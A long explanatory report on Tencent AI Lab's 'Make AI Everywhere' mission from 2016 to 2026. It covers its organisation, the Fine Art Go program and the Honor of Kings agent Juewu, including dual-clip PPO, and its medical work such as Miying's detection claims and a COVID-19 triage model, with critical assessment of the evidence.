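# Tencent AI Lab's "Make AI Everywhere" mission and research strategy, 2016–2026

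## The lab's mission and research plan, 2016–2018

Tencent AI Lab was the central artificial intelligence laboratory of Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs the messaging services QQ and WeChat. Tencent opened the lab in Shenzhen in April 2016 under the slogan "Make AI Everywhere" and closed it in March 2026. Its researchers published on machine learning, computer vision, speech and language. They also built programs to play Go and the mobile game Honor of Kings, and tried their methods in medical imaging, drug discovery and greenhouses.

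Tencent was founded in 1998 and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since 2004. Besides messaging, it runs social networks, online games, news, video and cloud services. When Fortune (2017) reported on the lab, Tencent was Asia's most valuable company, worth nearly $300 billion, and WeChat had more than 889 million monthly users.

The lab's leaders wanted to do basic research and apply it at the same time. In basic research, researchers work on general methods that aren't tied to any one product and publish the results in papers. The lab would also use those methods in application areas, the lines of business or industries that Tencent chose. Both kinds of work can benefit from a testbed, a setting such as a game or a greenhouse where researchers try a method and measure how well it works. Games were especially convenient because Tencent already sold them.

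### Why Tencent set up a central lab

Tencent began preparing for the lab in 2015, according to *Interview with Tencent AI Lab* (2017) by the AI news site Synced. Yao Xing, a Tencent vice-president, initiated the project and did much of the public explaining. He attributed the reasoning to Pony Ma (Ma Huateng), Tencent's founder and chief executive, who argued that Chinese internet companies had first succeeded because of the country's large population and now needed technology as well. In Xinhua Silk Road's *Tencent joins great AI rush* (2017), Zhang Tong, the lab's newly appointed director, said that a "product-driven" company wanted to become a "technology-driven" one.

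Tencent was also catching up. Google had founded Google Brain in 2011. The Chinese search company Baidu had 1,300 people in its AI business by the spring of 2017, according to China Daily's *Local tech majors mine data to develop top online games*. An analyst at the market research firm IDC told Xinhua Silk Road that Tencent had moved relatively late.

Tencent had AI teams before 2016, and it kept them. Youtu Lab, founded in 2012, worked on computer vision inside the Social Networking Group. WeChat AI worked on speech-to-text and chatbots inside the WeChat Group. Shen, who described these teams for the news site TechNode in early 2019, places AI Lab in the Technology and Engineering Group (TEG), Tencent's engineering division. The other two teams therefore worked alongside particular products, while AI Lab was supposed to serve the whole company. The CUHKSZ-Tencent AI Lab, a joint laboratory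 with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, describes AI Lab, its corporate parent, as a "company-level strategic initiative".

The three teams' subjects overlapped considerably, since AI Lab also worked on vision, speech and language. In its social responsibility report for 2018, *腾讯二十 向善而行* (2019), Tencent credits its medical imaging product Miying to AI Lab, Youtu and other teams. AI Lab differed mainly in being allowed to do research that no product team had requested.

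### Fields, capabilities and application areas

The research plan covered four fields. Liu Yongsheng, who led the lab's Go project, went through them in an interview with Synced in March 2017, and an undated company web page, Tencent's *Artificial Intelligence*, fills in the detail:

- Machine learning studies how systems improve from data, whether from labelled examples, from unlabelled ones, or from rewards for the outcomes of their own actions (reinforcement learning).
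- Computer vision covers recognising, editing and generating images and video, and working out where a camera is while it maps its surroundings.
- Speech recognition turns speech into text. The lab's version of the field also took in cleaning up noisy recordings and producing speech from text.
- Natural language processing deals with the meaning of text: answering questions, holding a conversation, translating.

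Across these fields the lab aimed at three capabilities, which Tencent (2017) listed as understanding, decision-making and creativity. The company did not formally define them, but the early projects make the division fairly clear. Understanding includes recognising speech, and decision-making includes choosing a move in Go. As an example of creativity, China Daily reported that a team at the lab was generating news stories, photos and music in the lab's first year.

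Yao and Zhang both emphasized theory, which is less common at internet companies. Yao told Synced that most work in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, relied on rules of thumb and experience, and that researchers would have to fill the gap in theory for the method to go much further. He said this was an important reason for hiring Zhang, a specialist in statistical machine learning who had taught at Rutgers University and worked at IBM, Yahoo and Baidu. Zhang joined in February 2017, and Tencent announced his appointment in March. In May it hired Yu Dong, a speech researcher from Microsoft, as deputy director and head of a new branch near Seattle.

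Liu described four application areas, all drawn from Tencent's existing businesses. Content AI covered recommendation and search, and social AI covered chatbots and virtual assistants for QQ and WeChat. Game AI was the one he thought set Tencent apart, and he raised the possibility that an AI might one day enter international League of Legends tournaments. Cloud AI meant selling capabilities such as face recognition to outside customers over the internet.

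That fourth area had no fixed name. Tencent's own statement of May 2017 called it "cloud services", Gao (2017) called it "platform tools" the same day in *Tencent sets up AI research lab in Seattle*, and the joint laboratory in Shenzhen uses "Platform AI". The variation is understandable, since content, social and games are things people use, whereas a cloud platform delivers technology to them.

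Two later lists show how much the plan changed. Yen-Hsiang Wang of the lab presented one in September 2018 at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, in a slide deck titled *AI technology development and applications in healthcare by Tencent*. The other appears in The Heart of Machines' 2026 report on the lab's closure, *Tencent AI Lab revoked, some personnel merged into mixed elements*.

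| Date | Source of the list | Tencent's own businesses | Other areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Liu, to Synced | Content, social, games, cloud | None |
| September 2018 | Wang | Games, content, social | Healthcare, robotics |
| March 2026 | The Heart of Machines | Games, digital humans, content, social | Life sciences, healthcare, agriculture, industry |

Healthcare quickly rose among the lab's priorities. In March 2017, Liu mentioned it only as a very long-term use for what the team had learned from Go. By November, Zhang was naming it alongside face recognition and translation, Zhu reported in *Tencent's plan to take AI everywhere*. A month later, Yu said in Xconomy's *Amid Global Race for A.I. Talent, China’s Tencent Sets Up Seattle Lab* that his branch had started on speech systems to help patients book visits and to record their conversations with doctors. Wang's slides list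 healthcare second, ahead of content and social.

The lists of 2017 and 2018 do not include agriculture. In July 2020 Ren Yuxin, Tencent's chief operating officer, told a conference in Shanghai that AI Lab programmers had been growing tomatoes remotely in a greenhouse in Liaoning, in a speech that Futu (2020) reprinted. Such lists can lag behind the work, so they are better evidence of when Tencent chose to present farming as part of the plan than of when the first experiment took place.

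### From papers to products

Yao put research and applied staff in one unit to address a common problem in corporate laboratories, that good papers never reach a product. Facebook at the time kept its research group, FAIR, separate from its applied group, AML. Yao told Synced that his lab was like the two combined and claimed, without offering evidence, that this made its process better than other companies'.

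The lab had roughly four engineers applying research for every scientist whose main work was research. In March 2017 it had about 50 scientists and more than 200 engineers. The engineers had backgrounds in product development, and their job was to bring technology into Tencent's existing products, according to South China Morning Post's *Tencent names Zhang Tong head of its artificial intelligence lab*. By early 2018 the lab had 70 scientists and 300 engineers.

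Zhang told Synced that the lab planned to support some of Tencent's major products first, and that its technology would mature in use. The lab would then offer this technology through cloud platforms inside and outside the company.

It is hard to judge how well the first step went. Tencent stated in May 2017 that more than one hundred products, including WeChat and QQ, used the lab's technology. Yet in November Zhu reported that the lab's results were in use in cloud services and the app store and would "soon" reach the social and games businesses. Either the early uses in WeChat and QQ were minor, or one of the accounts is imprecise. The figure also barely changed over time. The joint laboratory repeated "more than 100" when the staff stood at 70 and 300, and The Heart of Machines gave "over a hundred" in 2026. The figure doesn't show what the lab contributed to each product, and it is of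 almost no use for measuring growth.

Zhang said Tencent's store of data was another of his main reasons for coming. He said that staff had restricted access to it, that the company did not use personal conversations on WeChat, and that it would strip names from conversations, though he did not explain how. Tencent's data was less of an advantage when the lab worked outside the company's own businesses. Yu told Xconomy that medical data was difficult to get and that his team would typically train its systems on site in hospitals. Wang's slides on the obstacles in healthcare also start with inconsistent data formats and a shortage of accurately annotated data.

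Shen reported that company executives said the lab had no KPIs (key performance indicators, or numerical targets for judging staff). This makes sense for basic research, since a quarterly target would have pushed people towards whatever a product team wanted next. It is unclear whether the exemption also covered the engineers, whose job was to serve product teams. The lack of KPIs also left outsiders with no targets to judge the lab against. The lab did count its papers, more than 100 by March 2018, but that number is a poor measure of how far AI had spread.

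Customers outside Tencent got access to its AI mainly through an open platform, which the company launched in Shanghai on 18 September 2018. South China Morning Post's *Tencent releases open platform to help drive AI projects at other companies* describes more than 100 interfaces that developers could call from their own software through Tencent Cloud. Early customers used them to read handwritten documents and to identify details in garment manufacturing. AI Lab supplied machine learning. WeChat supplied the speech and language technology and a separate vision centre supplied the face recognition, even though speech, language and vision were three of AI Lab's four fields.

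Twelve days later Tencent reorganised and created a Cloud and Smart Industries Group to sell technology to businesses and governments. Youtu became part of that group, while AI Lab stayed in TEG. The platform had not unified the teams' work for outside customers either. *AI 泅渡* (王, 王 and 王, 2022), a Peking University case study of Youtu, reports that AI Lab, Youtu and WeChat AI had each been offering products to outside customers separately, and that Tencent did not make its cloud arm the single outlet until 2021. AI Lab therefore did not control Tencent's main channel for selling AI, despite its mission to "Make AI Everywhere".

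### The forum of March 2018

On 15 March 2018 the lab held its second academic forum, with about 20 invited experts. Yao set three aims there for the lab's next stage. Two of them, robotics and AI in medicine, are clear from every account. For the work in medicine, the lab announced a partnership with the publisher Nature Research.

Reports differ on the remaining aim. Zhao's *Tencent Establishes Robotics X Lab, Mapping out Plan for Tencent AI Lab*, written for the news site KrASIA, calls it "AI for the general use", which seems to mean practical tools. Borak's *Tencent launches Robotics X to prop up its AI and robotics* (2018) and Asia Times' *Tencent embarks on AI future with ‘Robotics X’ lab* (2018) call it "general AI", but they are not independent of each other, because both drew on the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

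The reports probably differ because of translation. The standard Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, a system that could handle the whole range of intellectual tasks people can, is 通用人工智能, literally "general-use artificial intelligence". If Yao used this term, Zhao translated it word for word, while the others used the standard English equivalent. None of the three reports gives his Chinese phrase, so this is uncertain, but artificial general intelligence is the likelier reading. It also fits what Zhang had said in January, in Asian Scientist's *An AI On The Prize* (2018). The long-term project that excited him was to connect language to vision, speech and action, first in virtual worlds and eventually in the real one. He said games were about decision-making but "very simulated".

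Even on that reading, the aim was vague. The reports of the forum contain no definition of general AI, no milestones and no target date. Six months later, Wang's list of the lab's application areas included healthcare and robotics but not general AI.

Tencent announced a second laboratory, Robotics X, as a counterpart to AI Lab. Both were in Shenzhen and part of TEG. Yao defined a robot broadly, as a link between the virtual and the real world that could be a loudspeaker, a pair of glasses or a humanoid machine. MIT Technology Review's *Tencent is putting a robot research lab in China’s manufacturing heartland* gave a research reason for the move, which was that software handling real objects poses problems that can feed back into work on vision and language. Zhang Zhengyou, a researcher who had spent 20 years at Microsoft, went on to direct Robotics X and later AI Lab as well.

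Zhang Tong left before carrying out the new plan. Chinese reports dated his departure to 31 December 2018, less than two years after he joined, and a Tencent spokesperson confirmed to Shen that he was returning to academia. The company did not name a replacement. His departure was a loss for the lab, which had hired him largely to strengthen its theory, though Shen called it only a potential blow to Tencent's research ambitions.

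### What "everywhere" left open

Tencent said "Make AI Everywhere" meant AI "for the benefit of people in all aspects of life". Liu used "ubiquitous" as a synonym and expected AI to become part of people's lives in many small ways, with no single mature product at the end. The direction was clear enough, but the plan lacked most of what one would need to check it. Tencent set no date or measure of success and did not rank the application areas. It also did not say whether "everywhere" meant its own products, other companies' products running on its cloud, or technology that anyone could use freely, so a paper, a chatbot in QQ and a hospital contract all counted toward the mission.

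Safety was not among the four fields, the three capabilities or any version of the application areas in the lab's stated plan. In December 2017, Xconomy asked Yu whether the Seattle branch was setting up processes for privacy, ethics and safety. He answered that speech and language were "probably less dangerous than other A.I. fields" and that no special team worked on ethics for them, though he described strict privacy rules for hospital data. His answer covered only two fields in one branch, so it does not rule out work on such questions in Shenzhen.

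Principles for AI came later, from Tencent's senior leadership. On 17 September 2018, the day before the open platform launched, Pony Ma told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that criminals in China had used AI to spread computer viruses more discreetly and to target fraud more precisely (Xu, 2018, *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum*). He also asked the industry whether AI would be known, controlled, available and reliable (Zhang, 2018, *Business leaders have their say on AI*).

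The Tencent Research Institute, the company's policy research arm, developed these into four principles under the acronym ARCC, pronounced "ark". AI should be available to as many people as possible and free of bias. It should be reliable, which includes testing, security and privacy. It should be comprehensible, so that people can get an explanation of a decision and challenge it, and it should be controllable by humans. *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019), a World Economic Forum article explaining the principles, classes them with self-regulation, at the lightest end of a range that extends to criminal and international law. Over the same period, Tencent adopted "Tech for Good" as a value, and Ma wrote in the 2018 social responsibility report that he hoped to make it part of the company's mission.

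All of this applied to Tencent as a whole, but two of the institute's clauses were directly relevant to the lab. One calls for defining the "application boundary" of AI, meaning where people should and should not use it, which is in some tension with the slogan "Make AI Everywhere". The other calls for precautions so that any artificial general intelligence or superintelligence serves humanity's interests. Yao had probably named general intelligence as an aim of the lab that March. Wang's September slides set out the lab's mission, fields and applications but do not assign anyone to these precautions.

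## Games as a testbed: Go and Honor of Kings

The lab's best-documented results came from Go and from Honor of Kings, a game Tencent makes. Games have winners, so researchers can tell whether a change to a program made it better. A program can also play millions of games without its mistakes hurting anyone, whereas a mistake in a hospital can harm a patient. Tencent could use the methods that worked in its own games, and strong players were already competing on its servers.

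Games suit reinforcement learning especially well. In reinforcement learning, a program, or agent, repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It learns to choose actions that increase its reward over the long run. A video game already supplies the environment, the actions and the rewards, as *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji et al., 2025) points out.

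The agent's policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a state. Go has too many positions to list in a table, so researchers train neural networks to approximate both functions. The policy network suggests good moves, and the value network estimates who is winning. In self-play, the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it always has opponents at about its own level.

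### Fine Art

In January 2016, when Google DeepMind published its Go program AlphaGo, Yao Xing asked Liu Yongsheng over Tencent's internal messenger whether he was confident about building one too. Liu knew little about the subject and spent the Chinese New Year holiday reading about it. On 4 March he had a first demo, which played at the level of an intermediate amateur.

A team of 13 developed the demo into Fine Art (Jueyi). It passed the level of a strong amateur by the end of June. In August, playing under a pseudonym on Tencent's online platform Fox Go, it beat its first professional. By 9 March 2017 it had won 406 of its 534 games there (76%), including games played by weaker early versions. Tencent told Synced that since mid-February Fine Art had been winning about 90% of its games against national and world champions.

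Fine Art's first big test outside Tencent's own platform was the Computer Go UEC Cup, an annual tournament between programs, held in Tokyo on 18 and 19 March 2017. It won all 11 of its games, according to TechNode's *Tencent's Fine Art wins Computer Go UEC Cup* (2017). Yang's *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* reported that the field of 30 included France's Crazy Stone and Facebook's DarkForest, and that Fine Art beat Japan's DeepZenGo in the final. AlphaGo's developers had reportedly declined an invitation, so the win doesn't show how Fine Art compared with that earlier program.

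It followed AlphaGo closely. Liu said the overall architecture "more or less" matched the one DeepMind had published. Both programs learned from records of human games and then from self-play, and both combined a policy network and a value network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones.

The team claimed as its own work the methods that made the value network more accurate and the ways of generating better training games through self-play. As an example of the benefit, Liu said Fine Art was much better than many other programs at capturing races, in which two surrounded groups of stones each need to capture the other first. He also credited professional players, who studied the program's games and helped the team find the causes of its mistakes. The team published no comparison showing how much any of this improved the borrowed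 design.

Yao and Liu both promised to release the details and the data in academic papers, but neither a paper on Fine Art nor its dataset seems to have appeared. Tencent did release a strong Go program, PhoenixGo, but a different team built it. 李 and 路 reported in *微信团队开源围棋AI技术PhoenixGo,复现AlphaGo Zero论文* that engineers on WeChat's translation team wrote it alongside their regular work. They followed the paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's later program that learned without human games, and ran the self-play on idle WeChat servers. In April 2018 PhoenixGo won an international tournament in which Fine Art also competed, and in May the engineers published the code. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, still lists PhoenixGo, along with a trained network that anyone can download.

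China's national Go team began training with Tencent's Go program, Fine Art, in April 2018, and two years later the Chinese Go association extended the arrangement by three years. Jiang Weijie, a former world champion who had lost to Fine Art in 2016, said the players used it mainly to study openings.

### From Go to Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, or hero, with its own abilities. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and computer-controlled creatures. These make them stronger and help them break through the turrets that defend the enemy base.

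Honor of Kings is harder for a program than Go in several ways. Go players take turns and see the whole board, whereas in Honor of Kings ten heroes act at the same time, the five on each team have to cooperate, and part of the map is hidden. A match also has about 20,000 frames, while a game of Go usually has fewer than 361 moves, so it's difficult to work out which actions led to the result.

The lab's Honor of Kings project was Juewu, which English-language reports often call Wukong AI. In December 2018 the lab published a model that predicted where on the map heroes should go next. In August 2019 Juewu beat five professionals in 16 minutes at a show match in Kuala Lumpur, according to Synced's *Tencent AI Trounces Pro Team in China’s #1 Mobile Game*. One match is very little evidence of Juewu's strength, but the team soon had more.

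*Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) covers the simpler one-against-one mode. For each hero, the system generated the equivalent of about 500 years of human play every day. The agent played best-of-five series against five professionals, each using a hero they specialised in, and won 15 games and lost one. It then lost four of 2,100 matches at a public event in Shanghai, where anyone who beat it won a $600 phone. Players mostly use this mode for practice, and it tests control of a single hero but not teamwork.

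### The 2020 system

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by an overlapping team from the lab and the studio that makes the game, describes the five-against-five system. The main problem was the number of possible hero line-ups. OpenAI Five, the program that had beaten the world champions at the similar game Dota 2, could play only 17 heroes.

A match uses ten different heroes, five on each side. To count the line-ups, one chooses ten heroes from a pool of n and then divides them between the two sides. That gives C(n, 10) × C(10, 5), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n:

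- With 17 heroes, 19,448 × 252 = 4,900,896 line-ups.
- With 40 heroes, 847,660,528 × 252 = 213,610,453,056 line-ups.

The larger pool has about 2.4 times as many heroes but nearly 44,000 times as many line-ups. An agent that gets random line-ups from the start hardly ever sees the same one twice, and it learns slowly or not at all. OpenAI had run into this when it tried 25 heroes. The Tencent team therefore went from easy matches to hard ones:

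1. It split the 40 heroes into four groups of ten, and each group into two sides that were about equally strong, judging by human players' results. Four separate networks, the teachers, each learned one of these fixed match-ups through self-play. This took 144 hours.
2. It trained a single larger network, the student, to imitate all four teachers. The student played the teachers' match-ups, and training moved its action probabilities and value estimates towards those of the relevant teacher. This step, policy distillation, took 48 hours and produced a student only slightly weaker than its teachers.
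3. The student went back to self-play for another 144 hours, now with line-ups that the system picked at random from all 40 heroes.

The whole process took 336 hours on 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs. The team also tried random line-ups from the start on the same hardware. After 480 hours, that agent had not settled, and its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 400 points below the target. The difference was modest with 20 heroes, where the staged approach took 144 hours and random line-ups took 192. The staged approach mattered more as the pool grew, which is good evidence that it addressed the line-up problem rather than just improving training in general.

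The clear score that makes games attractive arrives only at the end of a match, so the team used its knowledge of the game to add smaller rewards along the way. Killing an enemy hero earned 1 point, dying subtracted 1, and destroying the enemy base earned 2.5. During training, the value network also received information about hidden opponents, which made its estimates more accurate. The policy network, the only one used to play in the tests, did not receive this information.

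Before a match, the teams take turns picking heroes. To enable the system to do this, the researchers had the trained agent play itself and used 30 million samples from those matches to train a predictor of each line-up's chance of winning. The system then used Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead through the possible picks, as Fine Art had done with Go moves. This method won 86% of matches against random picking and 68% against picking the heroes with the highest win rates.

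### Dual-clip PPO

Thousands of processors play matches at once, so some of the data that reaches the learner comes from outdated versions of the policy. Ye and colleagues modified a standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to handle this, and the 2020 system used their version.

PPO works with two quantities. The ratio r is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data. The advantage A measures how much better the action was than the value network expected. For each action, PPO computes the following term and tries to make its average as large as possible:

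min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. This stops the policy from moving too far towards an action that happened to turn out well. It fails when an action was bad, so that A is negative, and the new policy is much more likely to choose it than the old one. In that case the minimum selects the unclipped term, which can fall without limit. For negative advantages, Ye and colleagues therefore added a floor, with a constant c greater than 1:

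max( min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ), c·A )

With the team's settings of ε = 0.2 and c = 3, a sample with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 10 has an unclipped term of −10 and a clipped term of −1.2. Ordinary PPO uses the lower value, −10, while dual-clip PPO sets a floor of −3 and uses that instead. The term stays at −3 however large the ratio becomes, so one outdated sample can't dominate an update. However, a sample at the floor no longer pushes the policy away from the bad action. The second clip still produced a stronger agent in the team's comparison for the 2020 system.

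### The tests and their limits

From February to April 2020, the agent played professional teams every week and won 40 of 42 matches. From 1 to 5 May, Tencent opened it to top-ranked players inside the official game, which had 70 million daily users according to KrASIA's *Players of China’s most popular game are training Tencent’s AI*. The agent won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%. By comparison, OpenAI Five's public test had 7,257 matches and was open to players of any rank.

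Few laboratories could have run such a test, and it is the clearest case of Tencent's products helping its research. However, players could enter as often as they liked, so the matches were not independent and the team's margin of error is too narrow. The agent's 14,767 losses would still be a good place to look for weaknesses. The test with professionals was far smaller, but they had ten weeks to try different strategies and still won only twice.

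The agent took 193 milliseconds to respond and made 80.5 actions a minute, against 80.3 for top players, so it did not win through sheer speed. It had an easier job of seeing the game, however. People read a crowded screen, whereas the agent received 9,227 numbers, such as heroes' health and positions, along with small maps straight from the game engine. The result is therefore strong evidence about decisions and control, but not about perception.

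The other main limit was the hero pool. Honor of Kings had 101 heroes in October 2020, and the agent could play 40 of them. By the same formula, the full roster allows about 4.8 quadrillion line-ups, of which the agent's pool covered roughly 0.004%. The team said it was already training an agent for the complete roster. Designers also change the heroes' abilities when they update the game, and the team ran all its experiments on one version.

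### Uses inside and outside games

All the uses the team documented were in Honor of Kings itself. Designers who adjust a hero normally need months of matches on a test server to see whether they have made it too strong, so the team built a tool that estimates the effect with trained agents instead. It also added weaker versions of the agent to the game as computer opponents and developed a preliminary AI to take over for players who lose their connection. A professional coach said that after copying some of the agent's play, his team earned slightly more gold and experience in some phases of the game. This is all the team's own account, and the team gave no figures in it for how much time the balance tool saved or how often designers used it.

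Juewu's superhuman strength made it important as research, but most of that strength was of little use in the product, and Tencent gave ordinary players a much weaker agent. Li and colleagues explain that an unbeatable opponent spoils a game, and that designers want behaviour they can predict and control. Most studios therefore still write rules by hand, which is also cheaper and easier to reuse in the next game.

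The lab was more open with this project than with Fine Art. In 2019 Ye and colleagues promised to share their framework and give researchers access to the game, and four universities already had a trial version. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) presented a research environment for testing whether agents can cope with unfamiliar heroes and opponents. Tencent's *Why Honor of Kings is the Ideal Competition Arena* (2022) describes a student contest won by an agent that five Tsinghua University students had built. Clark (2020) reported in *Import AI 225* that Tencent had also applied self-play to other games, including StarCraft II, the shooter ViZDoom and the Bomberman-like Pommerman, and planned to release its training software, TLeague.

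In 2017 Liu named healthcare, self-driving vehicles and finance as eventual uses for the techniques behind Fine Art, once the lab had moved on to games in which players have unequal information. Honor of Kings is such a game. In 2019 Tencent was still hoping for benefits in healthcare, manufacturing and agriculture, and the 2020 team added robotics. However, there seems to be no published case of Fine Art or Juewu being used in a car, a bank or a hospital. The lab did use reinforcement learning to control greenhouses, but it could not have reused the trained agents there. Juewu, for example, takes the health and positions of heroes as inputs, and its outputs are the game's controls. The algorithms, computing systems and staff's experience could have carried over, but this is hard to trace from outside the company.

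Language models allow a more direct test, because the same model can play a game and answer questions about other subjects. *Think in Games* (Liao, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent study, gave models a text description of an Honor of Kings match and asked them to choose among 40 team objectives, such as pushing the top lane. A model received a reward of 1 if its choice matched what a skilled human player had done in the recorded match, and 0 otherwise. The best model, built on an open model from Alibaba, improved from 82.89% to 90.91%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, scored 86.67% without this training.

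The 90.91% measures how often the model agreed with human players, not how often it won, so a model can lose points for finding a better move than the human did. Outside the game, the training changed most scores on seven general tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and following instructions, by a point or less. Logical reasoning scores rose by 0.6, 1.1 and 2.2 points in the three models the researchers checked. This is at most a hint that gains from the training carry over beyond the game, and Liao and colleagues present the results mainly as evidence that the training did no harm. They leave open whether the method would work in robotics or other real-world tasks.

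Other recent work also stays inside the game. In *What-If Analysis of Large Language Models*, Sui, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to forecast how a given action will change a match, and it was right 74.2% of the time. *MOBA-VL* (2026) presents an agent that plays from screenshots, which removes one of Juewu's main limits, its need for data from the game engine. This is a step towards uses outside games, since a road or a hospital ward has no engine to supply data. The researchers still had to record about 1,000 minutes of people playing Honor of Kings to train the agent.

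## Medicine and agriculture as testbeds

In medicine and farming, the lab lacked most of the advantages it had in games. Juewu could play the equivalent of centuries of matches in a day, but a greenhouse crop takes three to five months to grow. Medical images are also slow to prepare, because specialists usually have to label them before a program can learn to recognise a disease.

Mistakes are also more serious, since a patient can die if a tumour is missed. Besides the problems with data, Wang listed two obstacles in healthcare: products have to perform very well and fit into the way doctors already work. Tencent owned Honor of Kings and could release an AI player in it whenever it liked, but in medicine and farming, regulators, hospitals and growers had to agree. The main question about this work is therefore whether anyone used it outside trials.

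### Miying and the 90% figure

Tencent launched Miying, or the AI Medical Innovation System (AIMIS), in August 2017. It had six systems for different diseases, including cancers of the oesophagus, lung, cervix and breast, according to Marbridge Daily's *Tencent Launches AI Medical Imaging Product* (2017). AI Lab shared the work with Youtu and other Tencent teams.

The best-known of the six looked for early oesophageal cancer. In an endoscopy, a doctor passes a small camera down the patient's throat. Miying analyses the images to help the doctor diagnose cancer. In March 2018 Tencent's news site reported that Miying had a detection rate of up to 90%, took under four seconds and was used in more than 100 hospitals. Pandaily's *Tencent AI Lab and Nature Research jointly promote interdisciplinary R&D for AI*, an English translation of the article, says the device performs the whole examination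 in four seconds, but this must be the time it took to analyse the images.

A detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. It means little without the specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, because a system that flagged everyone would detect 100% of cancers but be useless for telling who has cancer.

Tencent's figure came without a specificity, but researchers have published both numbers for similar systems. *Deep Learning for Image Analysis in the Diagnosis and Management of Esophageal Cancer*, a 2024 review, cites a pooled analysis of 28 studies with a sensitivity of 93.8% and a specificity of 91.73%. It also describes a model with a sensitivity of 89.5%, almost the same as Tencent's figure, and a specificity of only 79%. Suppose that doctors screen 10,000 people, 50 of whom have early cancer. With a detection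 rate of 90%, the system finds 45 of them and misses five, but the number of false alarms varies widely:

| Specificity | Healthy people flagged | Share of flagged people who have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 91.73% | 823 | 5% |
| 79% | 2,090 | 2% |

The 90% may not even have been a detection rate. In August 2017, while the system was still in pre-clinical testing, Marbridge Daily reported it as the system's accuracy, the share of all results that are correct. In the example above, a system that never flagged anyone would still be 99.5% accurate.

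Neither report gives the number of patients or the source of the test images, and the source can greatly affect the results. One model in the 2024 review found 93.89% of cancers in its developers' internal test but an average of 72.5% in five sets of images from elsewhere. Most studies in this field also use existing images, so *Deep Learning for the Diagnosis of Esophageal Cancer in Endoscopic Images*, a 2022 meta-analysis, calls for more tests on new patients and in more varied populations.

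Miying gained official standing on 15 November 2017, when China's Ministry of Science and Technology named Tencent as the company behind a national open platform for AI in medical imaging. The platform helps outside researchers anonymise and label images and train their own models. China Daily (2023) reported that it had served 17 universities and research institutes, 23 public hospitals and 33 companies by November 2023, though the article reads much like company publicity. The ministry's choice shows confidence in Tencent's technical ability, but it was not a clinical test.

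As partners, AI Lab and Nature Research planned academic exchanges, support for research that combined AI with medicine, and a joint conference in Shenzhen in 2019. These plans could help the lab find collaborators and attract attention to the field, but they did not include an evaluation of Miying.

### The COVID-19 triage study

The lab's researchers gave a medical model a much better test in 2020. *Early triage of critically ill COVID-19 patients using deep learning* (Liang, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model meant to predict, from information available at hospital admission, which patients would become critically ill. The study counted patients as critically ill if they went into intensive care, needed invasive ventilation or died. The team came from AI Lab, Tencent Healthcare and several hospitals, and published the work in *Nature Communications*.

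The team used existing records of 1,590 patients at 575 medical centres across China, 131 of whom had become critically ill. It started with 74 items of information and kept the ten that best predicted critical illness, including age, breathlessness, X-ray abnormalities and the number of other illnesses.

The usual method for this kind of problem is a Cox model, which calculates a patient's risk score as a weighted sum:

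score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀x₁₀

Here each x is one of the patient's ten values and each b is a weight that the model learns from the data. Such a sum misses effects that depend on combinations of values, such as when a blood result matters more in older patients. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network to give higher scores to patients who became critically ill sooner. They then fed the network's output and the original ten values into a Cox model.

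The team measured performance with the concordance index, which is the share of patient pairs in which the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who became critically ill first. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the 20% of patients held back from training, the combined model scored 0.894 and an ordinary Cox model scored 0.876. The team reports that the improvement was statistically significant, but it was small, and most of the predictive power came from the choice of the ten values.

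The researchers then tested the model on 1,393 patients from other hospitals:

| Patients | Number | Critically ill | Index, all patients | Index, without patients missing many values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 940 | 94 | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Rest of Hubei province | 380 | 9 | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Guangdong province | 73 | 3 | 0.967 | 0.967 |

The paper's abstract lists the scores in the last column next to the full count of 1,393 patients, which makes the model look somewhat better than it was. The Wuhan result is solid either way, but the other two groups had too few critically ill patients to support firm conclusions. For all patients in the rest of Hubei, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.556, barely better than guessing, to 0.966. Still, the model placed only two of the 106 critically ill patients in its low-risk group.

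Liang and colleagues turned the model into an online calculator for hospital staff. More than half of the patients in the study lacked at least one of the ten values, so the calculator estimates missing ones. The team left tests on new patients to future work and did not measure whether the calculator improved care.

The study was also less independent than it appeared. In an *Addendum* (2021), the team acknowledged that it had not cited its own earlier prediction model, built from the same 1,590 patients. The newer model could estimate when, as well as whether, a patient would become critically ill, and the team had included nearly twice as many patients in the outside tests. Despite these weaknesses, the study is far stronger evidence than the 90% figure, because readers can see whom the researchers tested and where the model did badly.

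### Approved products

AI Lab also developed a microscope for pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue for disease. A pathologist normally sees one small part of a slide at a time and estimates by eye how many cells are abnormal. The lab's microscope identifies and counts cells as the pathologist looks at them, then combines the counts from different parts of the slide. Sunny Optical made the hardware, and the testing company KingMed Diagnostics supplied medical expertise.

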